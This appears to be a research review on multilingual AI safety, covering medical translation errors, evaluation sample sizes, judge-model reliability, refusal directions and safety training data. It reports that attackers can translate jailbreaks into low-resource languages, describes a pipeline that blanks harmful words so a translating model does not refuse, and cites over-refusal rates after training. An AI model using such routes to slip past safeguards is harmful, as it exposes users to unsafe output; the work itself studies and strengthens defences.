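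The best-known recent example is a set of errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article on the news site Rest of World, reports that smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes and intravenous antibiotics became intravenous insecticides. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited the insecticide error in its preliminary report.

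*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) reports the same errors. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic. Half came from World Health Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical risk it carried, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their work.

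Translations of the discharge notes failed to keep the meaning in 46.6% of cases, and translations of the general health information in 38.5%. Some of the errors were dangerous:

- In Tigrinya, the system consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide".
- An instruction to put no weight on a limb lost its negation and became the opposite.
- In Amharic, advice to take amoxicillin lost the name of the drug but kept the dose.
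- A warning to call the doctor after gaining 5 pounds became a warning about 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences partly for their many medical terms and deliberately included some that changed a lot when the system translated them back into English. In a smaller pilot, only 6% of translations into Arabic were inadequate, which suggests that the amount of available text matters, although the samples differed.

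The study also tested translation software, not a chatbot. A chatbot that writes directly in Tigrinya may make fewer of these mistakes, or different ones. But any system that translates its answers from English would pass such errors on to the user, even if the English answer were correct.

How much this matters compared with weak refusals depends on what people ask. Suppose speakers of a language send a chatbot 100 harmful requests and 5,000 health questions in a month. If the unsafe-answer rate rises from 1% to 10%, they receive nine more harmful answers. If the rate of dangerous medical errors rises from 0.1% to 1%, they receive 45 more dangerous errors. A single harmful answer could injure many people, so the counts don't settle which problem is worse. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa,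 who told Chandran that large companies concentrate on risks such as deception and bioweapons and pay little attention to failures of language.

Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the errors without changing the translation system. In one, a language model rephrased the English sentences before translation. In the other, the sentences were translated into Arabic and from there into the target language. In the discharge notes, rephrasing cut the share of high-risk translations in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points, and going through Arabic cut the share in Tigrinya by 6.8 points. Both methods also introduced new errors, and with either one "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Rewording a sentence can't supply a medical term the system has never learned, so the researchers suggest collecting translations of medical terms and adding them to the system's training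 data.

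## Does the shortage of text limit what safety evaluations can cover?

Most of the evidence about unsafe answers comes from a few dozen languages. A typical multilingual safety test covers only 10 to 20, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Testers need requests written in each language, but a safety test takes very little text. The people, the money and a reliable way to grade the answers are harder to find.

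### Which languages do researchers study?

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. They looked for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a professional body for language technology researchers, and discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety. Papers on English alone outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language.

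Researchers usually study smaller languages alongside many others. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages and so had little room for risks specific to Afrikaans speakers. About half of the English-only papers never mention that they are about English, so readers could easily assume their results hold for every language.

Lemofouet and colleagues searched more widely, choosing their 50 studies from about 1,500 records. They list several recent tests for South and Southeast Asia but only a few for Africa, including one for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. They considered only studies in English, so they may have missed tests published locally. The table lists some of the main tests, with a dash where Lemofouet and colleagues give no size.

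| Test | Languages | Size | Where the requests come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 10 | 28,000 items | Translation |
| MultiJail | 10 | 3,150 requests | Human translation |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | – | Translation, adaptation and native writing |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | – | Real conversations and checked machine translation |
| SEALSBench | 9, Southeast Asian | 266,000 requests | Local sources and translation |
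| SEA-SafeguardBench | Southeast Asian | – | Native-language requests about regional risks |
| UbuntuGuard | African | Queries from 155 experts | Local experts in six countries |
| MSafeTemp | Up to 60 | 700 English requests, many versions of each | Translation and localization by language models |

Even a large safety benchmark can have few items for each kind of problem in a given language. XSafety has 28,000 items, but they cover 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages, an average of 200 items per problem in each language.

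### How many requests does a test need?

Suppose testers want to show that a model gives unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of requests about one kind of harm in one language. If the true rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance that $n$ requests in a row all get safe answers is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the testers need enough requests that a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

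$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

To show with 95% confidence that a model gives unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, evaluators need about 300 requests with no unsafe answers, or about 470 if one answer is unsafe. XSafety has 200 items for each combination of language and safety issue, so even a perfect result would show only that the rate for that combination is below 1.5%.

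It takes many more requests to show that a model is less safe in one language than in another. To tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 4%, the number needed in each language is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96\big]}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

Using 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Testers who use the same requests in both languages often need fewer requests, because differences between requests partly cancel out. Asking one request ten times is not a substitute for asking ten different requests, and 300 variations on a few templates are not a substitute for 300 different requests.

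A programme covering ten kinds of harm in 100 languages would need these totals:

| Aim | Requests per language | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the overall rate below 1%, all harms combined | 300 | 30,000 |
| Put the rate for each kind of harm below 1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Tell 2% from 4% for each kind of harm | 11,400 | 1.14 million |

Averaging scores over languages can hide a dangerous result, though it could further reduce testers' work. Yong and colleagues show this with XSafety scores for four older models, where 100 would mean that every answer was harmless. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.6, but scored 62.6 in its worst language. Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2, and its lowest score was 70.1. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. The lowest score may matter more than the average because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose its weakest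 language.

### Is text the constraint?

At 30 words each, the 3,000 requests come to 90,000 words per language, about the length of a novel. HPLT 2.0 has almost 60 times as many words of Northern Sotho, one of the smallest languages in the earlier comparison of text collections. The 11,400 requests for the more precise comparison come to about 340,000 words. Speakers can write or translate the requests, so even a language with no web pages could have a safety test.

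Safety evaluations require little text relative to the time people spend translating requests and grading answers. The estimates below use the first section's illustrative grading rates (three people grade each answer, and each person grades 200 answers a day) and assume a translator can translate 50 requests a day.

| Task | Person-days per language | Person-days, 100 languages | Cost at $150 a day |
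|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 3,000 requests | 60 | 6,000 | $900,000 |
| Grading 3,000 answers | 45 | 4,500 | $675,000 |

A large developer could afford this once, but it would have to repeat the grading for every new model. Testing ten versions a year would take about 180 full-time graders.

Almost any language with a sizeable community of readers has three people who could spend a few weeks grading tests for ordinary harms. Specialised harms are more difficult because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or advanced hacking need graders who know both the language and the technical field. The test requests can themselves contain dangerous information, which could leak through any translator, translation service or grading platform that handles them. Export control laws may also limit who can see the requests. A language with thousands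 of fluent readers may therefore have no chemist who can legally and safely do this work.

A shortage of text does complicate one part of these specialised tests. Testers want to know how much a model helps an attacker beyond what the person could already do, so they need to estimate what a web search in the language being tested would find. If that language has few technical pages, a search may find almost nothing, and the same answer from a model could then help someone who reads only that language more than it would help an English speaker. Testers therefore can't assume that a baseline measured in English applies to other languages.

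Since nobody can test every language fully, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers: full tests for the highest-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. This approach makes sense for everyday use, where most users speak the larger languages. It works less well against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can machine-translate prompts into a language in the lowest tier. The Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

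### Translated and localized tests

Most multilingual safety tests start from English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them about safety. It found that developers often translated requests from English, reported averages that hid differences between languages, and made little use of local categories of harm.

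Translating an existing test is relatively cheap and lets testers ask the same questions in every language, but the translated test keeps the priorities of the people who wrote the original. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health test translated from English into an Indian language. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so the test might leave out questions that Indian users would ask about the disease's symptoms and treatment.

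A request can also be harmful in one place but not in another because the laws differ. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an international test by government institutes, describes a request that was meant to involve violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there.

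Weak translation software adds to the work. When the Canadian team used Microsoft's translator for Cantonese, the output often slipped into Mandarin and mixed in simplified Chinese characters, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. In this case, the shortage of Cantonese text slowed the testers down but didn't stop them.

Local authors can write about harms that have no English equivalent. In a Singapore-led exercise that the Frontier Model Forum describes, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded more than 1,000 times. For a set of health tests called Samiksha, community health workers in India told Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project which words people use for their symptoms and how long they want answers to be.

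But localized tests make it harder to compare languages. If a model gives more unsafe answers in Hausa than in Yoruba, and each test has its own requests, the reason may be that the Hausa requests are harder. Local authors may also leave out dangers that are rare where they live, such as an attack on a chemical plant. And they don't represent everyone who shares their language, since a request that seems harmless in a capital city may be a threat to a minority elsewhere in the country.

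Testers can get most of the benefits of both translated and local requests by combining a common translated set with a local set for each language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that fewer than half of the harmful behaviours appeared with both generic and local details, which supports using both sets. LinguaSafe already combines translated, adapted and native requests. Even a combined test will miss some ordinary usage if every request is in one standard language, because many people, particularly in Africa, routinely mix languages in a sentence.

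### Can a model grade the answers?

To avoid the cost of human grading, developers usually use another language model to judge the answers. That model must interpret the language of the answers and apply the rules about harm, but it may have learned to do both mainly from English text.

The institutes' test measured how often a model acting as judge disagreed with people. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They sent requests in ten languages to two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged every answer, and people then graded the same answers in the languages assigned to their institute.

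| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Swahili and Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Disagreement between the judge and the human graders doesn't follow the amount of text in a language. Japanese has far more text than Swahili, but the judge did much worse in Japanese. Some of the variation may come from the human graders, because different institutes graded different languages and may not have been equally strict. The requests also varied between languages. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them, and the Cantonese set had none.

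The judge's most common error, which had little to do with language, was to accept an answer that gave harmful help because it began with a warning. For example, one request was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge marked the answer acceptable, but the human grader did not, because the answer's tone and level of detail seemed to encourage the test.

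Other studies find that models judge less well where text is scarce. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, three judge models typically agreed with people on more than 85% of answers, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement in Swahili between a judge model and one native speaker, but the judge treated "they're still learning" as equivalent to the Swahili *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness"), which the native speaker found much harsher. With only one annotator, the study can't show how far other speakers would have agreed.

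Agreement of 95% sounds high, but it can conceal serious errors when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose that people and a judge grade the same 1,000 answers:

| | Judge marks it unsafe | Judge marks it safe |
|---|---|---|
| People find it unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| People find it safe | 30 | 930 |

They agree on 950 answers. But the judge missed half of the unsafe answers, and most of the answers it marked unsafe were safe. A judge that marked everything safe would score higher, at 96%.

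A measure called kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two labeled independently, each still marking the same share unsafe. In the example, $p_e$ is $0.05 \times 0.04 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.914$, so kappa is about 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

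Testers can correct for a weak judge if they know how it fails. If it catches a share $s$ of unsafe answers and wrongly marks a share $f$ of safe ones, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.05 - 0.031}{0.50 - 0.031} \approx 4\%$$

The testers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people grade a random sample. With three graders, a sample of 1,000 answers takes 15 person-days to grade, a third of the time needed for all 3,000. The estimate of $s$ would still be rough, because the sample would contain only about 40 unsafe answers. They would also have to recheck the judge for a model that writes differently.

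Many researchers skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers in the ACL's archive that discussed judge models, of which only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of the 33, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, though that language was sometimes English. Eight papers reported no check of any kind, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific language.

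The same survey cites Fu and Liu (2025), who tested judges' consistency across 25 languages. The average kappa was only about 0.3, and results were particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency. Another study in the survey found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. If a judge had the same bias when grading safety, it would overstate models' safety most in the languages where testers know least about them. The survey covers papers up to November 2025, so today's strongest models may be better judges, but testers would have to confirm this in each language.

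A shortage of text therefore limits evaluation mainly by weakening the tools, because judge models and translation software both learn a language from its text. The model under test may also write too poorly to grade. In the institutes' test, nonsense and invented facts were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and the graders added a "not applicable" label for answers they could not sensibly call safe or unsafe.

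### What governments and companies are doing

The institutes intended their test mainly to develop a shared method, and its results are too imprecise to show small differences. They used 100 to 251 requests for each kind of harm and ran the full test once per language. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. With 100 requests and a true rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

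The institutes were surprised that both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. But each figure compares English with the best of the other languages, and there were only 148 privacy requests, so chance could explain much of the smaller gap. The broader finding that results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English ones is more reliable. The network's third joint test was about AI agents, according to Japan AISI.

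In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*. They agreed to evaluate "multilingual capabilities" in a subset of languages and to work with local groups on tests for under-represented ones. Each company chooses its own languages, systems and tests. A company could probably keep this promise by publishing scores on translated exam questions, without testing safety. The newspaper's account gives no deadline for these evaluations, only for a second pledge to publish statistics on how people use AI.

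Bhatia and colleagues call the New Delhi commitments a major step but note that they are nonbinding. They want independent researchers to run evaluations too, because companies that grant access to their models can choose their own evaluators. So far, the main follow-up has been advice. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 cites the commitments and recommends reporting results and checking automated judges separately for each language, but it contains no new results. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), a partner in the Gates Foundation's later joint commitment, has called on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

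Published reports on individual models contain little about safety in languages other than English. In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed 24 leading models with such reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Developers may have done unpublished tests, and the count predates today's leading models. Industry-wide tests also cover few languages. AILuminate, from the consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

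### Who decides what to test?

Olofsson argues that the main problem is control, which counting languages misses. In her view, companies and international bodies commit a "dataset fallacy" when they equate having more data in a language with including its speakers. Outsiders still decide which harms to test for and what counts as a pass, while the speakers live with the failures. She adds that no major jurisdiction would stop a company from deploying a high-risk system that works reliably in one language and badly in another. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't require equal performance across the languages of the people a system serves.

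One of her examples is Kenya's 2022 election. Two campaign groups, Global Witness and Foxglove, submitted advertisements in Swahili that called for ethnic violence, and Facebook approved them. Swahili has more digital text than most African languages, and Swahili readers could have recognised the threats. More web text would not have given Kenyans a say in how Facebook reviewed its advertisements.

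People need measurements before they can use any control they have. The campaigners had to test Facebook's review in Swahili to show that it had failed. Coverage and control can also increase together. In the institutes' test, Kenya's representatives graded the Swahili answers, and their judgment overruled the automated judge's.

But Kenya's control was limited. The requests came from MLCommons, Meta and a Japanese research institute, so others had chosen the kinds of harm before the Kenyan graders began. UbuntuGuard comes closer to what Olofsson wants, because African experts wrote its queries. Neither group could stop a company from releasing a model that failed. To do that, speakers would need a law or a contract that makes release depend on the results in their language.

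## How much safety training data does a language need, and can scaling laws predict it?

When an evaluation shows that a model gives unsafe answers in some language, its developer has to decide how many safety examples to collect. In several studies, training on at most a few thousand examples per language sharply reduced unsafe answers, sometimes with no examples in the target language. The same methods reduced unsafe answers much less in languages the model could barely write. None of these studies gives a formula for predicting how many examples a language needs.

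### Why English safety training reaches other languages

Most safety training examples are in English, yet models also refuse many harmful requests in German or Thai, probably because they represent harmful requests similarly in different languages. Each layer of a model turns a request into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. They call the result the refusal direction, because strengthening it makes the model refuse more often and weakening it has the opposite effect.

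*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests whether languages share one refusal direction, using English requests and machine translations into 13 other languages. According to Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the earlier paper reports that the English direction controls refusals in other languages almost perfectly, as do directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai. But Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, and the effect was weaker there.

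Ivanova repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how well the model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale from 0 (the two groups overlap) to 1 (they are fully separate).

| Language | Joshi class | Harmful requests not refused | After strengthening the English direction | Separation |
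|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | 0.09 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |

The model rarely refused in Tajik or Bashkir, but strengthening the English refusal direction cut the share of requests it didn't refuse by just over half. The model can therefore refuse in these languages to some extent, and the main problem seems to be that harmful requests don't trigger refusal strongly enough. The figures probably overstate the danger, because they count every answer that isn't a refusal, including garbled text.

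Directions computed from Tajik and Bashkir requests had no reliable effect in any language. This may be partly due to the method. The original study computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model tended to refuse, and there are few such requests in a language where the model rarely refuses.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English direction in four African languages. They used models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters and requests that native speakers had corrected after machine translation. For each language they computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests, $r_{\text{lang}}$, and measured how much of the English difference, $r_{\text{en}}$, it retained:

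$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{lang}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos\theta \times \frac{|r_{\text{lang}}|}{|r_{\text{en}}|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two differences point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 59% as long as the English one. Multiplying the two gives a retained share of about 27%.

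| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |

In 11 of the 12 cases, less than a tenth of the English signal remained. The amount of text in a language did not predict the result. Swahili has more than twice as many words as Amharic in FineWeb2, but it had the lowest score of the four languages in Mistral. Rewriting the requests around local people and customs changed the scores by only a few points.

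The models' behaviour was consistent with these measurements. On average, they gave only about a 1% probability to any of the standard refusals that Oppong and colleagues checked for, in English or the target language. In one case Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it could not have failed to understand. Native speakers judged Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other three languages, which fits its higher retained share.

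Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, because they measured activations without changing them. Tokenizers also split Amharic into so many pieces that the splitting alone could distort its activations. None of the models had safety training aimed at African languages, so the results show how little safety carries over to those languages by default, not how hard it would be to teach.

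### English examples or examples in every language?

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on a single good answer to each request. When they have both a preferred and a rejected answer, they often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred one more likely.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) uses DPO to compare training in different languages. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. Language models wrote more than 100,000 harmful requests in each language, along with a refusal and a harmful answer to each. Filtering with guard models and checking that the text was in the right language left just over 4,000 requests per language, of which 2,889 were used for training and 1,400 for testing.

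They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove refusals, so any refusals had to come from the new training. The table gives average unsafe-answer rates for six larger languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six smaller ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

| Languages in training | Examples | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller |
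|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the 70-billion-parameter model's unsafe answers in the smaller languages, but the model still answered 19.8% of requests unsafely in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages cut those rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough.

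The results for the 8-billion-parameter model don't support that conclusion. Training on English examples alone left fewer unsafe answers in the smaller languages than training on examples in all twelve. Leaving English out of the full set also halved the rate of unsafe answers, which is hard to explain except as chance variation between training runs. After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped answering in the language of the question. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of the model's apparent safety may therefore come from refusing in English, which protects against misuse but is less helpful to a user who can't read English.

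Another set of runs trained the smaller model on 2,889 examples in one language at a time, so only the language changed. In four of the six smaller languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. The rate in Latvian was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training, and Latvian training left a rate of 35.0% in English. If a developer could use only one set of examples for this model, English would have been the best choice overall.

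These languages are a mild test of scarcity, since Polish is in Joshi and colleagues' class 4. The training and test requests also came from the same generator. On two independent toxicity tests, every version of the training cut the rate from about 20% to below 5%, with only minor differences between versions. So the advantage of training in all twelve languages may be smaller for requests unlike those in RefusEU.

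### A million prompts from 2,000 requests

Neuwinger and colleagues generated a much larger training set, as part of the MSafeTemp project whose test results appeared earlier. Developers who want to translate harmful requests often find that the translating model refuses. The project avoids this by removing the harmful content before translation:

1. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance.
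2. It translates the remaining text and writes two paraphrases in the target language.
3. It fills the blanks with harmful details, harmless ones or, for some requests, the names of local groups, institutions and events.
4. A second model checks the results and rejects those that have lost their meaning or are wrongly labelled.

Each request has three wordings per language, and each wording has up to five harmful sets of details, which makes up to 15 harmful variants per language. With 2,000 training requests and 44 languages, that is up to 1.32 million harmful variants.

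Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned four models on refusals and harmless answers from this set, mixed with general instructions, and then trained them with DPO on pairs of the models' own answers. The table shows results on their multilingual version of HarmBench, which they kept out of training.

| Model | Unsafe answers: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Harmless requests refused: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
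|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

All four models ended with fewer unsafe answers, but Olmo also refused seven times as many harmless requests. Scores on a school mathematics test fell by 7 to 16 points in all four, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may be due to the quality of the general instructions they mixed in.

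Languages outside the training set improved almost as much as those in it. This is encouraging for languages without translated safety examples, though the same pipeline generated both the training and test requests. On a separate toxicity test, two of the models improved and two got worse.

Neuwinger and colleagues did not train on smaller portions of the set, so the experiment can't show how many examples were necessary. They stopped at 15 variants because they noticed that further paraphrases and details added less and less variety.

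Their method adds safety training to a model that already covers the languages. If a developer first has to teach the model a new language, that training can weaken existing refusals even when the new text is harmless. Upadhayay and Behzadan found this in a 2025 study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe.

### Training without example answers

Writing good answers is usually the most expensive part of a safety dataset. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid it by letting a model learn from its own behaviour in English. They run two copies of the same model. The student copy sees a harmful question in, say, Bengali. The teacher copy also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali, which makes it more likely to refuse. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

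$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \, D\Big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{target}}, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{target}}, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x_{\text{target}}$ and $x_{\text{en}}$ are the two versions of the question, $c$ is the instruction, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $D$ measures how much the two copies' next-token predictions differ, averaged over the $L$ tokens of the answer. The weight $w_t$ is larger where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs from it.

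Qin and colleagues trained models on XSafety questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, with at most about 2,800 questions per language. They tested the models on MultiJail and counted both unsafe and invalid answers as failures.

| Language | In training? | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Qwen-3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |
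| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |

Llama learned to refuse in Swahili and Javanese without training on questions in either language. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left its Swahili failure rate at 50.8% and cut its score on a multilingual exam of general knowledge from 48% to 18%, while self-distillation left the exam score unchanged.

Qwen failed in Swahili mainly because it writes the language poorly. In a variant of the method where the student trains on the teacher's answers instead of its own, Qwen's Swahili failure rate was 63.8%. Invalid answers accounted for 57.1 percentage points of this and unsafe answers for 6.7. The model reasoned safely in English but could not then give a usable answer in Swahili. More Swahili text might fix this, but more safety examples probably would not.

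The method requires that the model already refuse reliably in English and that the translated questions be accurate. A language with no usable translation system could still benefit from training in other languages, as Swahili did, but only if the model writes that language well enough.

### Quality and quantity

A frequently cited result suggests that developers can save money by filtering training data. Lemofouet and colleagues report that 40,000 filtered Hindi examples matched or outperformed 200,000 unfiltered ones. The original study, *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), translated English training examples with a large language model that left code and formulas intact. But it describes gains in mathematics, instruction following and general command of Hindi, which are different from refusing harmful requests. It also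 found that mixing in English examples improved the Hindi model.

Some evidence suggests that quality matters for refusals too. In another study covered by the review, researchers trained models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing those refusals made the increase smaller. Adding more safety data can therefore make a model less safe if the added examples are poor.

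### Guard models

A guard model has an easier task than a chatbot, because it only labels text and never has to write in the language.

*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConsistentGuard, a safeguard model trained on only 1,000 examples. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, and part of its training rewards similar reasoning in different languages. On three datasets in six languages, it outperformed larger models trained on far more data.

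*CultureGuard* (2025) used far more data, with 386,661 examples in nine languages. Its developers adapted an English safety dataset to local cultures instead of only translating it. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the resulting guard model did better outside English than models trained on plain translations, and also worked in languages it had not been trained on. The two projects used different models and tests, so their results don't show that the extra 385,000 examples were wasted.

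*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) gives more detail on transfer between languages. Bansal and Mishra work for Repello AI, which sells security products for AI systems. Their guard model starts from XLM-R, an older model pretrained on 100 languages, and its larger version has about half a billion parameters. They sorted the 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents them, and chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group. They then translated 30,000 English examples into the 12 chosen languages other than English, for a total of about 390,000 examples including the English originals.

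They report scores as F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged requests that are really unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe requests that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In 11 languages with less data and no training examples, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese, the larger model's average F1 scores were between 82.6 and 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. F1 can overstate how well a guard model works, so these scores may not mean that transfer was almost perfect. A model that marked everything as unsafe would score 100 on a test made up entirely of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, and 67 on one that was half harmless. CREST did worst on JBB-Behaviors, which mixes harmful and harmless requests. It scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai.

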